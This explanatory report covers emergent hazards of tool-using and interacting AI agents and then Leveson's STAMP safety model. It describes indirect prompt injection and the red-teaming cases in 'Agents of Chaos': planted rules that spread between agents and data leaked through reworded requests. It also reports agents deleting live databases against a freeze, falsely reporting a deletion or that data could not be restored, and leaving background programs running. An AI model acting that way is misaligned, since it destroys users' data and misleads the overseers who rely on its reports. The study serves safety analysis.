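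Doshi and colleagues argue that the risk in agents comes less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data flows and contexts combine. The lack of a full specification makes this risk worse. An engineer can sometimes prove that two telephone features contradict each other, but only with a precise description of each feature and of the rule that combines them. An agent's tools usually come with only a few sentences of description, and a language model, rather than a specified rule, determines how they are combined.

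Some arithmetic shows how little a developer learns by testing tools singly. The number of ways to choose k tools from n is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Testing each tool separately covers none of these 165 combinations. Order also matters, because reading a private file and then sending an email is different from sending the email first. Counting each order separately gives 90 pairs and 720 triples. An eleventh tool adds one single-tool test, but 10 unordered pairs and 45 unordered triples.

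The number of combinations differs from the number of hazards, because most combinations are harmless (a calculator and a weather service, say), while a single pair may be dangerous in several ways. A developer can shorten the list by starting from a particular loss, such as a leak of private data. If four of the ten tools read private data and three others send messages outside the company, only 12 pairs can leak that data directly from a reading tool to a sending tool. But this shortcut works only for losses the developer has already thought of.

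### Private data that leaves through another tool

In the calendar example, the agent took a private detail from one tool and sent it out through another. Zave describes an older leak of the same kind. Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address, using a remailer that hides his real address and forwards her replies to him. When he turns on an automatic holiday reply, it answers Alice's next message from his real address, so she learns who he is. The remailer and the automatic reply both worked as intended, and nobody attacked either of them.

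Training a model to refuse suspicious requests is only partial protection. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and unrestricted use of the command line, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent managed the mailbox of a fictional man whose emails contained his social security number, bank details and medical information. A researcher with no authority over the agent asked for the social security number, and the agent refused. When he asked for the full emails instead, the agent sent them unredacted, including the number. The refusal seems to have depended on how he worded the request.

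Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not estimate how often such leaks happen. Their agents also ran on early-stage software with hardly any restrictions, so a commercial product might do better.

### Planted instructions

An agent often reads text that strangers wrote, such as a web page, an incoming email or a comment on a software project, and a stranger can put an instruction in that text. If a tool returns the text and the model follows the instruction as though the user had given it, the stranger is in effect using the agent's tools. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The usual losses are leaked data and damaged files.

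Telephones had a similar problem. When a traveller reaches his voice mail through a credit card service and presses "#" to give the voice mail a command, the credit card service treats the tone as an order to end the call. Zave lists such overloaded signals as a common cause of feature interaction, and the only cause on her list that internet telephony would ease. The problem has returned with language models, which receive instructions and data as the same kind of text.

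A planted instruction can leak private data only if the agent reads a stranger's text, has access to the data, and has some way to send it out. Removing any one of these abilities for the length of a task prevents the leak, but all three are useful. An assistant that could not read incoming email, for example, would be a poor one. Models do sometimes resist planted instructions. When Shapira and colleagues tried to spread one by broadcast, the agents identified it as a violation of policy.

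Doshi and colleagues observe that most research on controlling information flow in agents has focused on planted instructions. They think this is too narrow, because a model can make the same unsafe combination of tool calls by mistake, as in the calendar example.

### Broad permissions and ambiguous requests

People rarely list everything that an assistant must not do. A request to fix a login problem usually doesn't specify which fixes are acceptable, and a human contractor would rule some out through common sense and some fear of being sued. An agent can try any fix its permissions allow, including deleting the database if they cover that.

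Shapira and colleagues describe a small example of this hazard. A researcher asked an agent to delete one email that contained a fictional password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but it could use the command line. When she kept pushing, it raised the option of resetting its whole email setup. She agreed, then confirmed when it checked with her. The agent wiped the setup, and its owner had to reinstall it by hand. The agent had asked for approval before an irreversible action, as many safety guides recommend, but the researcher who gave it was not the agent's owner and had nothing to lose.

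### Stale readings

Both tool reports and documents can be out of date by the time the agent acts on them, as with the meeting room that somebody else books first. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported on four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Amazon said that only one of the four involved AI tools, and blamed that one on an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

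If Amazon is right, the agent didn't need control of the website to contribute to an outage, because a person followed its advice. But Amazon's account is disputed. The Financial Times saw an internal document, prepared for a meeting, that had originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

Safeguards can themselves cause an agent to read stale data. Replit, whose agent builds apps for users, now has the agent read live data through a read-only copy. Very recent changes take a moment to appear in the copy, so the agent may occasionally reason from old data. That risk seems worth taking because the agent cannot damage live records through the copy.

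### Reports that do not match the system

After resetting its email setup, the agent in *Agents of Chaos* reported that it had deleted the secret. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The agent had wiped the software on its own machine, which did not affect the provider's copy. Because the reset had happened, a log of successful commands would have supported the agent's report.

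A false report of failure can also do harm, because it may discourage people from attempting a repair. In either case, the user needs to check the affected system directly rather than rely on the agent's summary. A developer can automate that check, for example by having a separate program look for the message in the provider's mailbox.

### Three incidents with live software

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by telling Replit's agent in ordinary language what he wanted. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, which gives the fullest account, Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. But the freeze existed only as text for the model to read, and Replit offered no way to enforce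 one. Lemkin also had not realised that the agent's development work and the live app shared a database.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He restored it anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

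The second incident is much harder to establish. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Standard, reported that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon disputes much of the report. It attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second such outage at AWS.

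On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it alone. It used an access token meant for a limited function, but in practice the token gave broad permissions on Railway, the platform that hosted the company's software. The agent deleted a storage volume with a single command, which Railway ran without asking for confirmation. The recent backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

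Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of the rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. The founder, Jer Crane, began rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. The company eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

PocketOS is the clearest example of an emergent hazard among the three. Railway's delete command removed the volume it was given, and the token granted the access Railway had assigned to it. The backups would have survived many kinds of accident, but not the loss of that volume. At Replit, the agent disobeyed a plain instruction, which many people would call a component failure, but the deletion also required a shared database and a freeze that no software enforced.

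### User error, model error or permission design

People explained these incidents in three competing ways:

| Incident | User error | Model error | Permission design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin did not know how the databases were set up | The agent ran destructive commands during a freeze | Development and live work shared one database |
| AWS, December 2025 | Engineers left access controls misconfigured | Kiro deleted the environment | The tool reportedly needed no second person's approval |
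| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company left a powerful token within the agent's reach | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy | One command could erase live data and backups |

The explanations are compatible, and in each row the loss would probably not have occurred if any one of the three factors they name had been different. The dispute is about who should change something, which gives the parties reasons to prefer one explanation. For example, Amazon sells Kiro, and Crane had contacted lawyers. Replit's chief executive, however, accepted that his company's design was at fault.

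The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described how to restore a database, so the incident could be blamed on user error. Lemkin could have read the documentation instead of believing the agent, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge a statement like the one it made. But Replit marketed its agent to people who are not software engineers, and they would naturally ask it for help in an emergency. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups.

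Amazon's use of the term is odd, because misconfigured access controls are a fault in permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, again citing the Financial Times, that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The company also argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same incident. Gizmodo replies that an AI agent made the error, even though a person could have.

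Amazon's argument is correct but leaves out how often each kind of operator acts. Suppose a person and an agent each issue one disastrous command per 100,000. A person who issues 50 commands a day would issue a disastrous one about every 2,000 working days, or eight years, while an agent that issues 5,000 a day would do so about every 20 days. A permission that was tolerable for people can therefore be dangerous for an agent, even if the agent makes disastrous errors at the same rate per command.

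The evidence for model error shows clearly what the agents did, but it is weak on why they did it. Several reports quoted the agents' confessions. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reproduces one in which the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed and had not checked. A model writes such a confession afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and may only be producing what a plausible culprit would say. The Verge advises skepticism about these details, and the same caution applies to the "panic" at Replit.

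Better models should make these errors rarer, but the errors still happen. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those used by Replit and PocketOS, mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups recovered only part of the data. We cannot determine from one report whether the error rate has fallen, since people also use agents far more than they did a year earlier.

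Permission design seems the most useful of the three explanations for a developer, because a developer can change permissions today and the change does not depend on the model's judgement. However, an agent that cannot alter a live database must wait for a person who can. Permissions also cannot prevent every failure. The Amazon engineer who followed the outdated advice was presumably allowed to change the website.

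Permissions that apply to one tool at a time also cannot control how tools are used together. The agent that sent out the fictional man's bank details needed to read his email and answer people in the chat, so removing either permission would have made it useless. To prevent the leak, the developer would have had to restrict the two tools together, so that text from the mailbox could reach only the owner.

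## Hazards from AI agents acting on one another

Even if a developer restricts what each agent can do with its tools, the agents can still affect one another. One agent's message enters another's context, and when one changes a file or a price, the other reads the new version. Ordinary programs have interacted like this for decades. In *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006), Jeffrey Mogul collected cases of programs that worked well alone but misbehaved together, and sorted the misbehaviour into seven kinds.

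In a deadlock, each program waits for another, while in a livelock they stay busy without making progress. Thrashing programs waste their effort competing for a resource. In unwanted synchronisation, events the designers expected to be spread out happen all at once, and in unwanted oscillation, a system keeps swinging back and forth. A phase change is a sudden shift in how the whole system behaves. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different results.

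AI agents can get into most of these states too. They also send each other advice, rules and arguments in ordinary language, and this creates hazards that Mogul's list doesn't cover.

### The six agents in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues invited twenty researchers to try to break six AI agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had its own virtual machine and a human owner, and could rewrite its own instruction files. A timer was supposed to wake each agent every half hour to look for work, but the timers often failed, and most actions began with a message from a person.

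Seven of the eleven case studies mainly involved people testing agents one at a time. Two of these were the email reset and the leaked social security number described in the previous section. In three others, an agent gave a stranger 124 email records, about ten large attachments disabled an email server, and an agent deleted its memory files for someone who had copied its owner's display name. A researcher whose name Ash had published without consent kept rejecting Ash's apologies until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. Quinn's replies on politically sensitive topics broke off with an "unknown error" from its model's provider.

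Contact between agents mattered in the other four. In one, two agents talked for days. In another, an agent taught a second agent a skill, and in a third, an agent passed on rules that a researcher had planted. In the last, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got Ash to email a fabricated accusation to its contacts and try to post it on a social network for agents.

A red-teaming study like this cannot give failure rates or describe typical use. Twenty people trying to break the agents will find failures that an ordinary user might never meet. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so no one can calculate how often attempts succeeded. The study might also have missed hazards, because the agents rarely acted without a person's prompt and so had little chance to cause problems on their own.

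### Endless exchanges

Two agents that each answer every message can keep a conversation going indefinitely unless a developer gives them a condition for stopping. Shapira and colleagues tried to create such a loop after a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be caught in one. The agents' owner panicked and shut one down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

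The researchers first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, but the attempt failed when Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second attempt, Ash had to keep updating a file and watch for the updates to go stale. It started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare, but it sorted out the confusion in about six minutes. Finally, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and designed a protocol for coordinating agents during that time.

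This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both agents were following an odd instruction and their exchange used few tokens. A single trial in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,800 tokens on average, so the nine days of talk used about as many tokens as a dozen short tasks. The two background programs seem more worrying because they would run indefinitely and nobody would see them in the chat.

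Runaway loops also occur in ordinary use. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in live deployments, including runaway loops and unlimited retries, though some of these may have involved only one agent. A cap on messages or tokens would stop most loops, but it may also cut off a long task before it finishes.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

An agent usually cannot tell whether a statement from another agent is a checked fact or a guess. Suppose one agent misreads a delivery date, a second plans around it and a third books the staff. The third agent sees a complete plan with nothing to suggest that the date is wrong.

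*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tests how far an error travels by planting one false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracking the share of agents that adopt it. When the agents worked in a chain, the share rose with each step. Repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. If an agent has a 20% chance of adopting the error each time a mistaken neighbour sends it a message, it has about a two-thirds chance of adopting it after five messages. An agent with many neighbours is therefore more exposed, even if it is fairly sceptical of each one. The planted error probably spread more easily than an accidental one would, because models are trained to trust their instructions.

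A group of agents can also turn weak evidence into a confident answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, yet the system gave a confident figure.

Kim and colleagues made the best-known measurement of error amplification. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same token budget and tools. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both.

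| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the logs of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is not the ratio of failed tasks between independent teams and single agents, which they put at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The table gives a similar ratio of 1.18, since independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%.

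*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that 17.2 could not be a ratio of failure probabilities. If n agents each fail with probability p, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability at most n × p, or n times the probability for one agent. The largest teams that Kim and colleagues tried had nine agents, so the ratio could not exceed 9.

The independent agents' high figure reflects the fact that nobody checked their work. It cannot come from one agent misleading another, because these agents exchanged no messages. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success. The result supports having an orchestrator check the work, but it is not evidence that errors multiply seventeenfold as agents talk.

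### Unsafe practices that agents copy

Agents can pass on habits, both good and bad, as well as facts. In one of the harmless cases, Doug had learned to download research papers and taught Mira how. His first instructions failed because the website hosting the papers blocked her machine with a test meant to keep out bots, but he suggested another address that worked.

A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and added invented holidays with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the constitution without being told to. Shapira and colleagues show that the planted rules reached Jarvis, but not that Jarvis obeyed them.

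The same kind of contact can also make agents safer. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Later, after a routine reminder to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned her that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. She agreed to refuse such requests from that researcher and asked their owner for guidance. Shapira and colleagues list this among the failed attacks, separately from the eleven main cases.

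A developer who blocked all advice between agents would lose these warnings too. It seems better to let agents pass on warnings freely and require a person's approval before an agent adopts a new standing rule.

### Conflicting changes to a shared resource

Two agents can each make a correct change and still leave the wrong result. Suppose a warehouse has ten lamps and two sales agents read the stock record at the same moment. The first sells three lamps and writes down seven, then the second sells two and writes down eight. The record now shows eight lamps, but only five are left. Both agents subtracted correctly, but the second started from an outdated number.

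*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists write conflicts and stale reads among the failures that other researchers found when agents shared a database. Kim and colleagues counted coordination failures, including mismatches between agents' records, misread messages and conflicting assignments. These failures were most common in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

Database engineers solved the lamp problem long ago with locks, which allow only one program at a time to change a record. But locks can cause deadlock, which is on Mogul's list. If one agent has locked the calendar and needs the room list, while another has locked the room list and needs the calendar, both will wait forever.

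### The same mistake from a shared model

Developers often have one agent check another's work. This helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose three agents check each payment and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of fraudulent payments. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same frauds, the figure could be as high as 10%, which is no better than a single check.

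Shapira and colleagues observed a small example of this with Doug and Mira, two agents that ran on the same model. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, then congratulated each other on their "good redundancy". But they had checked the email by asking the chat account whether it belonged to their owner, and an impostor would also have said yes.

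Better models may not solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. Capable models should agree when they are right, but a group may also drop a correct objection, as happened in one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

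The obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to mix models, as Maas recommended for AI systems generally, but this can make a team less capable. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while debating teams with mixed models scored 2 points higher. The test measured overall accuracy, not whether shared mistakes became rarer.

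### Herding and oscillation

Agents can cause trouble together without exchanging messages if they all respond to the same signal. Suppose that 10,000 homes each have an agent that charges an electric car when power is cheap, which is exactly what the household wants. The price drops at two in the morning, every agent starts a 7-kilowatt charger, and demand jumps by 70 megawatts. The price rises, all the agents stop charging, and the price falls again.

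Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly the agents react. If each swing is k times as large as the last, the swings shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. At k = 1.2, a 5% swing in demand grows to about 31% after ten rounds.

Darius and colleagues include herding in a scenario about a smart electricity grid. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* explains that the scenario's agents work at four levels, from single households up to trade across borders. Because the scenario is constructed, it can show that herding is plausible, but not that real grid agents would react strongly enough to cause it. The best real evidence comes from the crash of 2010, when older trading programs reacted to one another's sales.

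Engineers can keep the agents from all acting at once by having each one wait for a random time first. Some households would then miss the minutes when electricity is cheapest, but that seems a small loss in exchange for a steady grid.

### Tacit collusion

If two shops let agents set their prices, each agent may learn that its rival matches any price cut within minutes. Cutting prices then gains nothing, so both agents keep them high and customers pay more. The agents do this without exchanging messages or agreeing on anything, and each is maximising its owner's profit as instructed.

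Darius and colleagues construct an example of this in their energy market. Experiments with simpler software than language models also provide evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the other, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually returned to a high level.

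Mogul's list does not include this hazard. The system works well for the sellers, so an analyst will notice the hazard only if they have listed overcharging customers as a loss.

### How agent teams fail in practice

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to count such failures. They closely studied 150 traces (full logs of a team's run) and developed a list of 14 ways in which teams fail. These fall into three groups: the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They then used a language model to apply the list to a larger set of traces from seven popular frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the total as 1,642 traces.

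*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in an early version of the study by Cemri and colleagues, design problems made up about 42% of failures, misalignment between agents 37% and poor checking 21%. These shares are only a rough guide. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failures because they changed between revisions of the study, and the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

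The heading "misalignment between agents" also covers failures that could happen to an agent working alone, such as drifting away from the task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list to a different system and puts 32.3% of failures under this heading. Only 2.7 of those percentage points came from an agent that withheld information or ignored what another had told it, and much of the rest could happen without a second agent.

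*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied agents working together on puzzles such as mazes and seating plans, and found that many failures began when an agent stated or assumed something without confirming it. However, human experts often disagreed about how to label these failures. Their agreement on one category scored about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on Cemri and colleagues' list scored 0.88, on a slightly different measure.

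*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some failures on the older list, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in this setting, but new ones can, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have done the job. A company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents therefore can't assume that the older list covers its risks.

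All these studies count failures to finish a task, so they measure reliability more than safety.

### Three classifications

Three groups published different classifications of multi-agent risks in 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, classifies risks by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against others' interests. The report also describes seven conditions that make these outcomes more likely, such as network effects.

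The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, limits its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* to agents that a single organisation controls. The report identifies six ways these agents can fail, including cascading errors, communication breakdowns, weaknesses shared by agents built on the same model, and a tendency to conform.

Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, ask which interactions between AI agents could harm a large part of society. According to Help Net Security, the patterns they found include agents that learn from one another's output until its quality declines, echo chambers, and small groups of agents that gain influence over many others. Darius and colleagues call the work of Hammond and colleagues the closest to their own, and say their own work generalises many of the risks it describes.

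The Gradient Institute's list is probably the most useful for a company running its own agents, because the company can test for each item. It is less suited to tacit collusion between competitors, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a main category. The evidence also varies a good deal from one hazard to another:

| Hazard | Nearest item on Mogul's list | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endless exchanges | Livelock | Staged experiment, reports from live use |
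| Errors passed on | Phase change, loosely | Experiments with planted errors |
| Copied practices | None | Single cases from red-teaming |
| Conflicting changes | Deadlock, if locks are used | Benchmark experiments, reports from live use |
| Same mistake at once | Unwanted synchronisation | Experiments and single cases |
| Herding and oscillation | Unwanted synchronisation, oscillation | Real crash with older software, constructed grid scenario |
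| Tacit collusion | None | Simulation with simpler software, constructed energy scenario |

The hazards with the widest possible consequences, in the last two rows, have the least direct evidence from language models.

### From local to catastrophic harm

The losses in *Agents of Chaos* were small. An owner had to reinstall an email program, and some tokens were wasted. For the same mechanisms to cause a catastrophe, the agents would have to control something many people depend on, such as electricity, payments or medical supplies. Their actions would also have to be hard to reverse, or spread faster than people could stop them.

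If one shop's stock record shows the wrong number of lamps, a parcel arrives late. An equally simple error can do more harm when many agents make it at once. If hundreds of hospitals ordered drugs through agents built on the same model, and all of those agents misread a supplier's notice in the same week, patients could go without treatment before anybody noticed the pattern. The hospitals could not borrow from one another because they would all be short at the same time.

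A large number of agents is not enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. Hundreds took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which caused a serious security breach but not a catastrophe. Power grids and hospitals also have safeguards that do not depend on AI, including circuit breakers, reserve stocks and staff who notice when a delivery is missing. A catastrophe would happen only if these safeguards also failed, or if someone had removed them because they thought the agents made them unnecessary.

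Harm on this scale could also build up slowly. In their second scenario, Darius and colleagues imagine agents that assess people for social services and pass on their assessments. According to Help Net Security, the results gradually become lasting scores that affect who can get help. No single decision looks like an accident, so an emergency stop would not help. Someone would have to look at the scores of thousands of people to notice the problem.

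## The STAMP model of safety as control

Leveson published STAMP in 2004, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In this model, a safety constraint is a condition that must hold to avoid a hazard, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when broken parts, outside disturbances or interactions among the parts of a system violate a safety constraint, and the people and devices responsible for the constraint fail to enforce it.

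Most older models explain an accident as a chain of events. Leveson objects that investigators have to choose where the chain starts and what links the events. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, asked to take the Rozo approach, and a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between these undisputed events, each of which accounts for the whole sequence. An investigator could choose pilot error, because the pilot didn't check the new course, but the list also includes a chart that used a different code from the computer's and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

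### Constraints in place of events

Leveson illustrates the alternative with an accident at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

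Every part met its specification, but the system lacked a constraint requiring water to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. An engineer can turn that constraint into a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) adds that a mechanical interlock could have blocked the catalyst valve while the water valve was closed. She calls this a passive control, because it maintains safety just by being there. An active control has to detect, measure and interpret a problem, then respond before the loss occurs. Each of these steps can go wrong, but designers often have good reasons to prefer active controls, such as flexibility or lower weight.

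### The control loop

STAMP describes active enforcement as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues a command, called a control action. An actuator, such as the motor on a valve, carries out the command on the controlled process. A sensor measures the result and sends feedback to the controller. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process and how that state will change. It then uses the updated model to choose its next command.

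A thermostat has a small process model, with the current temperature, the target and perhaps a rule or two about heating, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger one. Leveson thinks wrong process models can explain most accidents in which parts interact badly. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave because he wrongly thought its doors were closed.

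Missing feedback can cause damage even when the controller is competent. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software rather than the pedals.

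The loop also takes time. Actuators may respond late, the process may change slowly, and sensors may report only at intervals. A water utility needs both a quick measurement of leftover chlorine, which gives a rough sign of contamination, and an analysis of samples, which is slower but more accurate.

A person who supervises an automated controller also needs a model of how the automation behaves. The pilots near Cali had a poor model because they did not understand how the computer labelled beacons. Software that only gives advice is also part of the control loop, since it controls the process indirectly through the person who follows the advice. For this reason, Leveson rejects the common argument that such software cannot be safety-critical. If Amazon's account of its website outage is right, the agent that passed on outdated advice from a wiki had this kind of indirect control.

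### Managers and regulators

Every controller is also part of a process that somebody else controls. Operators answer to managers, who set work instructions and budgets and receive incident reports and audits. Companies answer to regulators, insurers and courts, and regulators answer to legislatures. Managers need process models too. A refinery manager needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and how well staff are trained, while the chief executive needs a less detailed picture of every site.

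Leveson traces the loss of a Milstar military satellite to a wrong model of this kind. A data file for the launch vehicle contained a typing error. No group of developers tested the software with the real file, because each thought another group was doing it.

Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with information passing between them. An aircraft manufacturer tells airlines what it assumed about how they would use the aircraft, and the airlines report back on how it performs. For AI tools, this exchange is often missing, so the developer of a calendar server cannot tell its users which combinations with other tools are safe.

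In her 2026 restatement, Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This suits AI agents, because nobody has good failure probabilities for them. But a diagram of controls doesn't show how often a design is likely to hurt someone, which a manager choosing between two designs will still want to know.

### How controls weaken

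Before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary cut costs by shutting off the refrigeration, postponing maintenance and reducing the workforce, though no single decision made the plant deadly. Then a worker washing out pipes left out a disk that should have kept water away from the chemical in the tanks, which led to the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off an accident. Nobody can prove that, but a similar leak had occurred the year before, with far milder consequences.

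Leveson takes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen the idea that people adapt their work to save time and money, and that these adaptations push an organisation towards the limit of what is safe. This drift has a direction, so an organisation can watch for it.

Controls can also weaken because parts of a system change at different speeds. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq. The jets had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones.

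Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and checking that they still hold. At Moerdijk, a check on the catalyst's composition could have warned Shell. For an office agent, one assumption might be that it can send messages only within the company. Someone who later connects a new tool could break that assumption without knowing that anyone had relied on it.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect organisations to relax their safeguards on AI after a lucky period without accidents, the same complacency that Shrivastava and colleagues described.

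### An AI agent as a controller

The control loop fits an AI agent fairly well. The model chooses the control actions, and its context and saved memory serve as its process model. Tools that change something are actuators, tools that read something are sensors, and their results are feedback. The controlled process is whatever the agent works on, such as a mailbox or a database.

An agent's context mixes its goal with its feedback, so a tool result can change the goal, for example when it contains planted instructions. A thermostat keeps its target separate from its temperature reading, so a faulty sensor cannot change the target. An agent also relies on what its model learned in training, which is harder to inspect than the context.

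Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of causal factors for each element of the loop. They assumed a human controller and put the AI inside the controlled process, so applying their factors to an agent as the controller is an adaptation. The examples below are invented:

| Element | In an AI agent | Causal factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model and its instructions | Missing safety constraint | No rule keeps private details out of notices |
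| Process model | Context and memory | Inaccurate picture of the process | The agent takes the live database for a test copy |
| Control action | A tool call | Delayed | A cancellation goes out after the fee is due |
| Actuator | A tool that changes something | Inadequate operation | A tool moves every meeting in a series instead of one |
| Controlled process | Mailbox, files or database | Change over time | Outside contractors join a staff mailing list |
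| Sensor | A tool that reads something | Inadequate operation | A search returns only the first 50 records |
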